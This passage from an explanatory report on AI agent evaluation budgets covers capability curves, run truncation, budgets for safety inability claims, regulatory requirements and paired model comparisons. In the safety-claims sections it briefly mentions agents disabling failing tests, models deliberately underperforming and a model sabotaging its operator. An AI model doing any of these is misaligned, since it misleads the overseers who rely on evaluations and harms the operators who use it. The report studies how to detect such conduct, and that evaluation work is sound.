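McFadyen and colleagues used the same logs to test whether a fixed budget is better spent on one long run or several short ones. They simulated the short runs by cutting off long ones at an equal share of the total budget. The table gives the averages across models at each benchmark's cap, and the budget at which ten runs began to do better than one.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total | Ten runs better from |
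|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 tokens |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million tokens |

On the first two benchmarks, the agent has no tools and can produce a complete answer within a few thousand tokens, so splitting the budget across ten fresh attempts helps even when the total is fairly small. On the other three, it has to explore files or test code first, so a tenth of the budget is often too little, and splitting helps only when the total is very large.

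With ten attempts, a grader also has ten chances to pass a wrong answer by mistake. For Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues checked their grading model against two stronger ones and found one false pass among 2,186 wrong submissions. At that rate, false passes could add at most about 0.5 points over ten attempts, far less than the 19-point gain.

The HealthBench figure is less reliable. The grader's scores differed from the stronger models' scores with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1. Some of the 28-point gain is probably grading noise, because the ten-run figure takes the best of ten scores, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but that would apply to an average, not to the best of ten.

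On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports the opposite on open-ended tasks, where a solution can always get better. In long runs, agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually fell behind independent attempts with the same number of tokens. Human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate. The two results are compatible if extending a run helps only until the agent runs out of new ideas, which happens at different points on different tasks.

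### What changes from one model to the next

Two agents with the same pass rate can differ in how much they gain from a larger budget. Suppose each makes five runs on each of ten tasks and passes 20 of the 50. The first agent solves four tasks in every run and never solves the other six. The second solves every task in two runs out of five. Allowing five attempts per task instead of one would not help the first agent, but it would let the second solve all ten tasks instead of four on average.

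McFadyen and colleagues separate these cases with three measures. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, so that one lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the successful runs use. In the example, the first agent has a reach of 40% and a reliability of 100%, while the second has a reach of 100% and a reliability of 40%.

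Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks in this analysis, which excluded the network attack because it is a single task. From the oldest model to the newest, the fitted chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath but by only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved on only four of the six benchmarks. The largest reduction in tokens was on the other cybersecurity benchmark, a set of 71 short hacking challenges, where the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest. These token counts are not fully comparable, because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens. On the 27 challenges that every model could solve, the newest still needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

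Most of the progress between these generations therefore came from solving more tasks, and solving them more often, and less came from using fewer tokens. An evaluator who keeps the budget that suited an older model may miss some of that progress. AISI found that the budget also affects estimates of how long a task a model can complete. Newer models did better on average, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

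### Caps in dollars

McFadyen and colleagues obtained their low-budget results by truncating long runs, so the agents never worked under the smaller limits. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) instead reran every task under each cap. The benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks set in ten invented companies. The score is the share of grading criteria an answer meets, averaged over three runs per task, so it gives partial credit and is not a pass rate.

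They tested five models at caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. The harness enforced each cap as a number of tokens, on the assumption that 90% of tokens are input and 10% output. With an input price of p dollars and an output price of c dollars per million tokens, a budget of B dollars allows

1,000,000 × B / (0.9p + 0.1c) tokens.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a dollar bought about 71,000 tokens. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost $1.25 and $4.25, so a dollar bought about 645,000. The table shows how many percentage points the score changes as the cap rises.

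| Model | Tokens for $1 | $1 to $5 | $5 to $10 | $10 to $50 | $1 to $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 71,420 | +30.4 | +6.3 | +6.7 | +43.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74,070 | +11.2 | −0.2 | +1.3 | +12.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 185,180 | +5.4 | −0.5 | +4.2 | +9.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 645,160 | +4.1 | +0.5 | 0.0 | +4.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 208,330 | +3.5 | −1.8 | +1.1 | +2.8 |

Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% at $1 and 55.2% at $50. At $1 it scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks, more than three times as often as any other model. Muse Spark had the best score at $1, 47.2%, and gained little at higher budgets. Grok's gain over the whole range of budgets is too small to distinguish from zero.

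Price explains much of the contrast between Claude Fable 5 and Muse Spark. With $10, Claude Fable 5 had about 714,000 tokens and scored 48.5%, while Muse Spark had close to the same number with $1 and scored 47.2%. But price can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly the same token allowance as Claude Fable 5 at every cap and gained less than a third as much. Claude Fable 5 seems to need more tokens before it can finish an answer.

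By $50, the cap constrained only 0% to 16.9% of runs, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 spent an average of $32.36 per run, and Muse Spark spent $5.25.

In a separate experiment, Benchek and colleagues compared their standard cap of 5 million tokens with no limit at all. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored slightly higher with the cap. Under the cap, the harness showed the model at each step how many tokens remained. Benchek and colleagues suggest that this count pushes a model to settle on an answer, while a model without a limit keeps exploring after it has found its best one. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two conditions differed both in the limit and in what the model was told about it. The curves of McFadyen and colleagues could not have shown higher scores under a cap, because they credit the best answer in a run rather than the last.

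### Why costly tasks score lower although higher caps help

Raising the cap increased scores, but Benchek and colleagues also compared tasks under the same cap and found that models tended to score lower on those that cost more. Under the $5 cap, Claude Fable 5's score was about 10 points lower for each extra dollar a task cost. Not every model showed a clear trend at every cap, but all the statistically significant trends were negative.

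The following invented numbers show how both can be true. Half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the agent attempts all of them under each of two caps.

| Tasks | Mean cost, $5 cap | Score, $5 cap | Mean cost, $10 cap | Score, $10 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $1.00 | 80% | $1.50 | 85% |
| Hard | $4.00 | 20% | $8.00 | 35% |
| All | $2.50 | 50% | $4.75 | 60% |

The agent scores higher on both easy and hard tasks when it spends more on them, but pooling the tasks makes spending look harmful. Under the $5 cap, the hard tasks cost $3 more than the easy ones and score 60 points lower, so each extra dollar seems to lower the score by 20 points. Spending also seems to lower scores under the $10 cap. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses in the combined data. It happens here because hard tasks both cost more and score lower.

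Benchek and colleagues consider task difficulty the most plausible explanation for their data, though their design can't prove it. To estimate the effect of the budget, they subtracted each task's score under one cap from its score under another, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. An evaluator with data from only one cap can't do this, and should not read a negative link between cost and score as a sign that agents are spending too much.

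### When a larger budget barely helps

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report a clear case in which agents failed at the limit but not because of it. This collaboration between government AI safety institutes tested two open models, called Model E and Model F, on hacking challenges in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. One set, Cybench, has 40 professional-level challenges, and the other, Intercode, has 79 that were much easier for both models. The agents made ten runs per task.

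On Cybench, about 81% of Model E's failed runs had used up their tokens, but doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to its success rate of around 10%. Seah and colleagues conclude that Model E was using its tokens unproductively. Model F, by contrast, often called a tool that let it give up, and only 19% of its failed Cybench runs reached the 2.5-million limit.

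Seah and colleagues also simulated smaller budgets by counting a run as successful only if its total token use was within the simulated limit. This gives the same curve as the method of McFadyen and colleagues if a run ends as soon as it succeeds. On Intercode, Model F solved more than half of the tasks with 125,000 tokens. For both models and both sets of challenges, the gains from further tokens became small before the budget reached 1 million.

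These plateaus were observed in two models with one set of tools. When the institutes removed the Python tool on Intercode, the agents worked around its absence, but token use rose about 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A token limit that is ample with one set of tools may therefore be restrictive with another. Doubling the budget once is also a limited test of whether a pass rate has levelled off. On their own hacking challenges, McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

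The most direct way to find out whether a limit caused a failure is to repeat the run without it. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build a cheap system, such as one based on a small language model, that could take over a large workload from the expensive model behind the agent. It then removed the token limit and repeated the runs that had run out of tokens. Some agents improved substantially, but 47 of the 60 resulting systems still did worse than the expensive model working directly, compared with 48 before. Many agents had delivered poor solutions without using up their budget.

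### Cutting finished runs or running them again

Evaluators can estimate the pass rate at a lower budget by cutting off long runs at that budget, without running the tasks again. Every point on the curve then comes from the same runs, so chance differences between separate sets of runs don't distort the comparison. This is a fair substitute for new runs if the agent would have acted the same way under the lower budget until it ran out.

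That is a reasonable assumption when the agent isn't told its budget and nothing else in the harness depends on it. The first million tokens of a 10-million-token run then represent the agent's work as well as a run capped at 1 million tokens would. For example, the search agent described earlier hardly searched more under a higher limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* attributes this to a fixed routine that ends when the agent finds a plausible answer.

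Cutting a longer run short is not a fair substitute for running the agent under a lower cap if the agent plans around its budget. An agent told it has 10 million tokens may spend the first million reading, but with only 1 million it might start writing at once. The same paper found that agents shown their remaining budget adapted their search strategy to it. For such agents, a cut run is likely to understate what they could do under the lower cap.

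*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* indicates how large the error can be for small open models on short repair tasks. With a cap of about 1,500 tokens, the main model fixed 53.5% of the programs when the prompt did not mention the cap and 57.9% when it did. An evaluator who cut off uninformed agents' runs at the cap would therefore have underestimated the informed agents' pass rate by about 4 points.

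When the experimenters replaced the information about the budget with a neutral sentence saying that the task was one of a batch of evaluations, the model fixed 60.7%, so the budget information was apparently not what helped. They tested only one such sentence, so it is unclear why it helped. But the result means that even a small difference in the prompt can make cut runs a poor guide to new ones. Stronger agents on longer tasks may make better use of a stated budget.

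The rules for ending a run also affect the pass rate measured at each budget. *APEX-Accounting* gives a model that reaches its token limit one more turn to submit an answer, which can earn partial credit. An evaluator who cut a $50 run at $1 would usually find no answer and score it zero, although the same model with a real $1 cap might have submitted something useful. A ledger that reserves tokens before each call has the opposite effect, because it can stop a run before the budget is used up. Cutting a longer run at the full budget would then count successes that the ledger would have prevented.

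Resubmission causes a similar problem. An agent told that it can resubmit may submit early, while one allowed a single submission may spend longer checking its work. Cutting a run after its first submission therefore does not show how the agent would have performed if allowed only one. Comparing one long run with ten short ones also depends on cutting runs, since it treats the first tenth of a long run as a complete short run.

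Evaluators can test the assumption by rerunning a random sample of tasks at one lower budget. If the new pass rate matches the one calculated by cutting off the original runs at that budget, within the margin of error, the rest of the curve is more credible. The margin should come from resampling whole tasks, as Benchek and colleagues do for their scores, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

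Truncating recorded runs can't show what would have happened above the cap. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) describes a method for single answers with a limit on output tokens, which records each attempt as correct, incorrect or unfinished. For an unfinished attempt, the evaluator knows only that it would have needed more tokens than the limit. The same record sets bounds on the pass rate of an agent that answers once per run. If four of ten runs pass, three end with a wrong answer and three are unfinished, the pass rate of these runs under a higher cap would be between 40% and 70%. The exact rate depends on how many of the unfinished runs would pass, and the results from Model E show that they may all fail. AISI is working on methods to predict high-budget results from runs with smaller budgets but still lists this as an open question.

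## Deciding whether the budget is large enough for a safety claim

A safety evaluation usually has to show either that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network, or that it cannot. One verified success shows that it can, but showing that it cannot is much harder, because a failed run may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

### What successes and failures prove

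Evaluators still need to read the transcript of a success, since the agent may have found the answer online or disabled a failing test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns of both. Even a genuine success shows only what the model can do with the tools, feedback and budget it had, but a later test with a larger budget can't overturn it.

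A failure is harder to interpret, partly because "the model cannot do this" leaves out who would be using the model. Evaluators can test a narrower claim: that a particular actor, with particular resources, could not use the model to carry out a particular task. That claim has five premises:

1. The test tasks are no harder than the real one.
2. There were enough failed runs to rule out a low but useful success rate.
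3. The budget was at least as large as the actor could spend, or a larger one would not have helped.
4. The tools, prompts and any further training were at least as good as the actor's, and the model did not deliberately underperform.
5. All of this stays true for as long as anyone relies on the claim.

A few failed runs are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. An agent with a 2% chance of success per run will fail ten runs in a row 82% of the time, yet an actor who can afford 100 independent runs, and can recognise a success, has an 87% chance of at least one. After ten failures in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still 26%.

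The budget premise fails if the capability curve is still rising at the cap and the actor could pay for more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Suppose a company has decided to add safeguards once the success rate reaches 20%. A test with 2 million tokens puts this model far below the threshold. If every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points, as it roughly did in AISI's tests, each doubling adds about 5.4 points and the model crosses the threshold at about 14 million tokens. AISI's runs with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, so many actors could afford more than the 2 million tokens used in this test.

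AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a case in which a token cap caused failures. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest hacking challenges on every attempt. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

A flat curve can also mislead. The simulated attack on a company network that AISI calls The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen a completion rate of zero at every budget, which looks like a plateau. Counting how many of the attack's 32 steps the agent completes can reveal progress long before the first full success.

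A safety claim that is sound at the time of the test may not hold later, because the same actor can afford more tokens as they get cheaper, and someone may build a better harness.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

In July 2026, AISI published an analysis of how many tokens agents need for tasks of different lengths. It covered 211 software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, and 78 of AISI's own hacking challenges. For each task, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The data roughly follow a power law:

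tokens needed = constant × (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0

Doubling the time a task takes a human therefore multiplies the tokens by 1.6 to 2. Because the pattern appears even among the successful runs that used the fewest tokens, AISI suggests that it reflects the work a task requires and not just agents wasting tokens.

A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first. If an agent needs 0.5 million tokens for a half-hour task and 4 million for a four-hour one, a cap of 2.5 million doesn't affect the short task but makes the agent fail the long one every time.

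This matters for a popular measure of progress, the time horizon. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has an 80% chance of success. With 2.5 million tokens per task, for example, AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its hacking challenges. To obtain such a figure, evaluators fit a curve in which the chance of success p falls as the human time h rises. A common form is

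p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log2(h) − a))

where a and b come from the data. Setting p to 0.8 gives log2(h) = (a − ln 4) / b. As in a capability curve, successes beyond the budget count as failures, so a smaller budget shortens the horizon.

In AISI's data, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. The estimate for the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

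The apparent rate of frontier progress also depended on the budget. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubled every 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days at the smaller. At the midpoints of these ranges, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in six months at the larger budget and about 5-fold at the smaller.

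AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token cap so that it could compare models over time. It also said that without the cap, the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate their horizons. The longest challenge in the suite took 12 hours, and only six took 8 hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any challenge it tested. The July analysis used a penalised fit, which can give a finite horizon even when a model passes nearly every challenge, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty. The evidence that horizons lengthen with the budget is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon at 50 million tokens.

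### Estimating the budget for a longer task

An evaluator who knows what one task needs can use the power law to estimate the budget for a longer one:

new budget = known budget × (new human time / known human time)^α

The Last Ones can serve as the known case, with 20 hours of human time and 30 million tokens. A task that takes a person four working weeks, or 160 hours, is eight times as long. With α = 0.7 it needs 8^0.7 ≈ 4.3 times as many tokens, and with α = 1.0 it needs eight times as many.

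| Human time | Tokens if α = 0.7 | Tokens if α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 30 million | 30 million |
| 40 hours | 49 million | 60 million |
| 160 hours | 129 million | 240 million |
| 1,000 hours | 464 million | 1.5 billion |

These estimates could be far too low. The power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, so a typical run needs more. Tasks that no agent solved are missing from the data, and if many of them were long tasks that needed more tokens than the cap allowed, the true exponent is higher than the fitted one. AISI's rule of thumb is that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and week-long work takes billions. A thousandfold increase in tokens from one hour to a 40-hour week would imply an exponent of about 1.9, well above the fitted range.

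The estimates could also be too high. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest challenges on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens, although each would take a human at least 8 hours. Human time is a rough guide to how difficult a task is for an agent, and AISI has tested the relationship only for hacking and software. The table is more useful for spotting budgets that are plainly too small than for showing that a budget is large enough.

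### When the full budget is unaffordable

Running every task at the actor's full budget can cost too much even when each run is cheap. No run in AISI's 50-million-token tests cost more than $60, but a reliable estimate requires many tasks and several runs of each.

One way to save money is to stop adding tokens once performance levels off. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found some evidence that such points exist, with performance levelling off past some number of tokens in every release period it studied. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a budget that was informative for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

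The plateau may also come from the test setup. McFadyen and colleagues list turn caps, timeouts and poor context management among the possible causes. Even if one long run has stopped making progress, fresh attempts may still make some. *When Agents Slow Down* identifies an inflection point in an agent's progress that helps determine how to divide tokens among several sessions.

The budget with the lowest cost per success can be smaller than the budget at which the success rate plateaus. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the cyber tests, proposes cost per success as a measure of whether an attack is economically feasible. This cost tends to fall as the budget grows and then rise again. Suppose ten runs with a 10-million-token cap cost $20 in total and four pass, while ten runs with a 50-million-token cap cost $60 and six pass. The cost per success rises from $5 to $10,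 but an evaluator who chose the smaller cap would miss a third of the successes.

An evaluator can report a lower bound without further testing, for example by writing that the model solved 30% of the tasks with 50 million tokens and was still gaining 5 points with each doubling of the budget. Readers may drop the qualification and quote 30% as the model's ability. A lower bound also can't show that a model is below a danger threshold, so whoever has to decide must either pay for more testing or act as though the model might be above it.

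Evaluators can extrapolate to estimate performance beyond the cap. If a model solves 10%, 15% and 20% of tasks at 2.5, 5 and 10 million tokens, three more doublings at the same rate would bring it to 35% at 80 million. The real figure might be 22% if the curve flattens, or 50% if a group of long tasks becomes solvable at once. A forecast that uses an older model's slope would probably be too low. An evaluator can check the method by running a few tasks to 80 million tokens and comparing the results with a forecast based only on the first 10 million.

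Another option is to save the large budget for the hardest tasks, as AISI now does. With 100 tasks and five runs each, a 50-million-token cap allows up to 25 billion tokens. If only the ten hardest tasks get that cap and the rest get 5 million, the maximum falls to 4.75 billion. But ten tasks are a small sample, and a person may misjudge which tasks are hard for an agent. If the evaluator instead selects tasks the agent failed in a low-budget first round, some would pass on a second try at the same budget. To separate the effect of the larger budget from luck, the evaluator also needs to rerun some of the selected tasks under the lower cap.

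### MirrorCode and budgets of billions of tokens

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR, shows what very large budgets can reveal. An agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and test its own version against a set of examples, but it has no internet access. To pass, the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly in every test, including hidden tests, which average 34% of the total.

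Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks allow only about $1 to $10 per task. One run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. In another run, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks for the same work. A $10 cap would have stopped this run after 4% of its spending, and it would have counted as a failure. The rebuilt program failed one of 2,001 tests, a rare case in a minor command, so it misses the benchmark's strict standard. Epoch AI still considers it essentially complete.

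The public leaderboard gives each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days. It uses 30 tasks with three runs each, so testing one model would cost $234,000 if each of the 90 runs cost $2,600. The seven-day limit would have ended the 19-day run however many tokens were left, so even with a budget this large, a failure may come from the limits. Claude Opus 4.7 led in June 2026 with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), but the other 44% does not show what the model is unable to do.

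There are also reasons to be cautious about the successes. The programs are open source, so models have probably seen the originals in training. However, agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they apparently had memorised, which suggests that memory was not the main factor. MirrorCode tasks also suit long runs unusually well, because an agent can keep comparing its output with the original's. A commenter on *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an Alignment Forum post, expects less impressive results on work that would be hard to delegate to a huge team of people who each know little about the project. Many dangerous tasks may be like that, but breaking into a computer, like a MirrorCode task, often gives clear feedback.

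### Elicitation before the final runs

A large budget can't make up for a bad prompt or a missing tool. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist that its researchers use to find such problems. They establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They then fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try the prompting techniques that might help. They report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failed attempts.

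The protocol also affects the choice of actor. Malicious users differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. An expert with $1,000 may therefore get more out of a model than a novice with $10,000.

Trying many prompts on the same tasks can inflate the final score, because some will work by chance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, drawing on AISI's protocol, recommends three separate sets of tasks. Evaluators explore freely on two to five tasks, tune their setup on about 70–80% of the total and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. With 40 tasks, that leaves 8 to 12 for the final runs, which is very few to support a claim that a model can't do something. The Network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in each set matters more than its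 share. The guidance isn't specific to agents, but the Network considers many of the practices relevant to them.

### What rules and company frameworks require

In 2024, METR advised developers to "perform as much elicitation as possible", including with more test-time compute, but described its recommendations as only reasoned guesses. Requirements have since become more formal, though they still rarely include numbers.

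The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the act's rules on these models starts on 2 August 2026.

Developers who sign the code agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and the code names test-time compute as one thing they can adjust. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". They must also match how they expect people to use the model, for instance with equivalent tools. Evaluation teams must receive "adequate compute budgets, including to allow for sufficiently long model evaluation runs", and enough for parallel runs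 and reruns.

These requirements fit the premises of an inability claim well, but the code does not specify how much compute is adequate. It describes one attacker in detail, a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. But that definition sets the standard for protecting a model against theft, and the code does not apply it to evaluations. An evaluator who borrowed the €1 million figure would have to justify it separately.

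Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) likewise describes actors without setting an evaluation budget. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team, such as "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. Testing that threshold with a few dollars per run would provide little evidence about what such a team could do.

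The policy's threshold for automated AI research is closer to a usable number. One way to meet it is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers "at competitive costs (i.e., within a factor of 5)". If a task takes an engineer 40 hours at $150 an hour, the human cost is $6,000, and a model could spend up to $30,000 and still be competitive. An evaluator who stops the agent at $100 can't rule out that it would finish the task within that limit. This is only a rough estimate because the threshold applies to the whole research staff, not single tasks.

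The main sections of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, set no minimum amount of compute for evaluations. This version also lacks the separate chapter on capability assessment that an earlier version had. Anthropic now says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it relies on regular risk reports that must describe the evaluations and their results. This lets Anthropic adapt its tests quickly, but outsiders have no stated budget to judge them against.

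Developers report some of what they try. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking evaluations and results from five attempts in some evaluations related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These entries show that the developer varied the budget, but not whether it matched a plausible attacker's.

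### Whose budget to match

Evaluators cannot afford unlimited elicitation, and if they had to test every larger budget, they could never conclude that a model is safe. Unlimited elicitation is also unrealistic, because no real actor has unlimited money and oracle feedback may give the agent more help than an attacker would have. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that evaluators must weigh thoroughness against cost, but leaves open whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

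This is a good argument against an unlimited standard, but it doesn't justify choosing whatever budget is convenient. An inability claim only has to cover the actors it names. If the concern is a lone amateur, a few hundred dollars per attempt may be generous, but testing for what a state or a large criminal group could do requires far more. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at different budgets show what actors with different levels of funding could do.

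Matching a rich actor's total spending is still difficult, because the actor can concentrate on one target while the evaluator has to cover many tasks. With $1 million, an evaluator can run 100 tasks five times each at $2,000 per run. An attacker with the same money could spend it all on 500 runs at one task. If all five of the evaluator's runs at that task fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per run is 45%. For the same money, the evaluator could instead choose ten tasks close to the feared attack and run each 50 times. If all 50 fail, the limit for that task drops to about 6%, but the safety claim covers fewer kinds of attack.

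Some risks involve no outside actor. If the concern is that a model might sabotage the company that uses it, the relevant budget is the compute the company gives the model in its daily work. Anthropic's policy allows an early safety case against sabotage to "rely heavily on capability limitations". Such a case would need tests at least as long as the model's longest internal assignments, so a company that lets agents work for weeks can't base it on runs that end after an hour.

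## Comparing models and harnesses fairly

Most published evaluations compare two or more arms and report which is better. Arms that differ in price, speed and verbosity can't have equal budgets in every unit at once, so the evaluator has to choose which unit to equalise, and that choice can determine which arm wins.

### What "the same budget" can mean

Suppose arm A runs an expensive, slow model and arm B a cheap, fast one. A million tokens cost $10 in arm A and $2 in arm B. In an hour, arm A gets through 2 million tokens and arm B 5 million. Their (invented) capability curves look like this:

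| Tokens per task | Arm A | Arm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 30% |
| 2 million | 50% | 40% |
| 5 million | 60% | 55% |
| 10 million | 70% | 55% |
| 20 million | 70% | 55% |

Arm A is ahead at every token count, yet it loses two of the four comparisons that an evaluator might make.

| Equal budget | Arm A | Arm B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million tokens | 50% | 40% | A |
| $10 | 40% (1 million tokens) | 55% (5 million tokens) | B |
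| 1 hour | 50% (2 million tokens) | 55% (5 million tokens) | B |
| Each arm's own plateau | 70% (10 million tokens) | 55% (5 million tokens) | A |

Giving each arm the same token budget shows which one does more with a given amount of text. This works best for comparing two harnesses that use the same model. The results are harder to interpret when the models differ, because a large model uses more computation per token than a small one, and developers divide text into tokens differently.

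Comparing arms at equal dollar budgets shows a buyer which to choose for a fixed sum per task, but a price change can alter the result. The ranking can also depend on the sum. In the bookkeeping benchmark described earlier, Muse Spark led Claude Fable 5 by 35 points when both had $1 per task, but trailed it by about 3 points at $50.

Comparing arms at equal time is right for someone with a deadline, though the result depends on how busy the provider's servers are. Running each arm until its score plateaus shows what it can do when budget doesn't limit it, which is the subject of most claims about capability and safety. Evaluators then have to report spending beside the score, since arm A may need $100 per task to reach 70% and arm B only $10 to reach 55%.

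An evaluator who gives every run a generous budget and logs its tokens, dollars and time can make all four comparisons from the same runs, as long as cutting a run off at a smaller budget is a fair substitute for a new run with that budget.

### Same tasks, compared in pairs

Both arms should attempt the same tasks, so that the evaluator can compare them task by task. If a_i is the share of arm A's runs at task i that pass, and b_i the share of arm B's, the estimated difference over n tasks is

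D = [(a_1 − b_1) + … + (a_n − b_n)] / n

with a standard error of s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the n task differences.

Pairing removes the effect of differences in task difficulty from the comparison. Suppose two arms each pass half of 100 tasks, with one run per task. If they attempted separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference in pass rates would be 7.1 percentage points. If they attempted the same tasks and their outcomes differed on only 14, it would be 3.7 points.

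McNemar's exact test uses only the tasks that one arm passes and the other fails, because the rest don't show which arm is better. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if each of these tasks were equally likely to favour either arm. Five tasks that all favour one arm give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03, so a comparison with fewer than six differing outcomes can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

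One run per task is still a weak basis for a comparison. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeated twelve unchanged arms ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between an arm's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even for the arms run at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely next token, because the servers' calculations are not exactly repeatable. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions.

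Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers to a given question. Applied to agents with k runs per task in each arm, this means that the variance of D is roughly

(σ_task² + σ_run²/k) / n

where σ_task² measures how much the true difference varies between tasks and σ_run² how much the outcomes vary between runs. Wang finds that in paired comparisons the noise in the answers is usually the larger part, so averaging over several runs helps a good deal. If σ_task² is 0.04 and σ_run² is 0.10, for example, 100 tasks give a standard error of 3.7 points with one run per task and 2.4 with five. No number of runs would bring it below 2.0, and only more tasks would help.

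An evaluator who runs 100 tasks five times each and treats the results as coming from 500 independent tasks would underestimate the standard error, calculating 1.7 points instead of 2.4. Resampling whole tasks, as described earlier, avoids this error. Five runs per task is common in practice, and the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least that many, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026).

Reruns also reveal noise that a statistical test across tasks misses, because all runs from one day may share a slow server or an unannounced change to the model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 experiment that compared identical systems using one score from each. Up to 26% of these comparisons showed a "significant" difference at the 5% level. It helps to alternate the arms on the same machines and repeat the whole comparison on another day.

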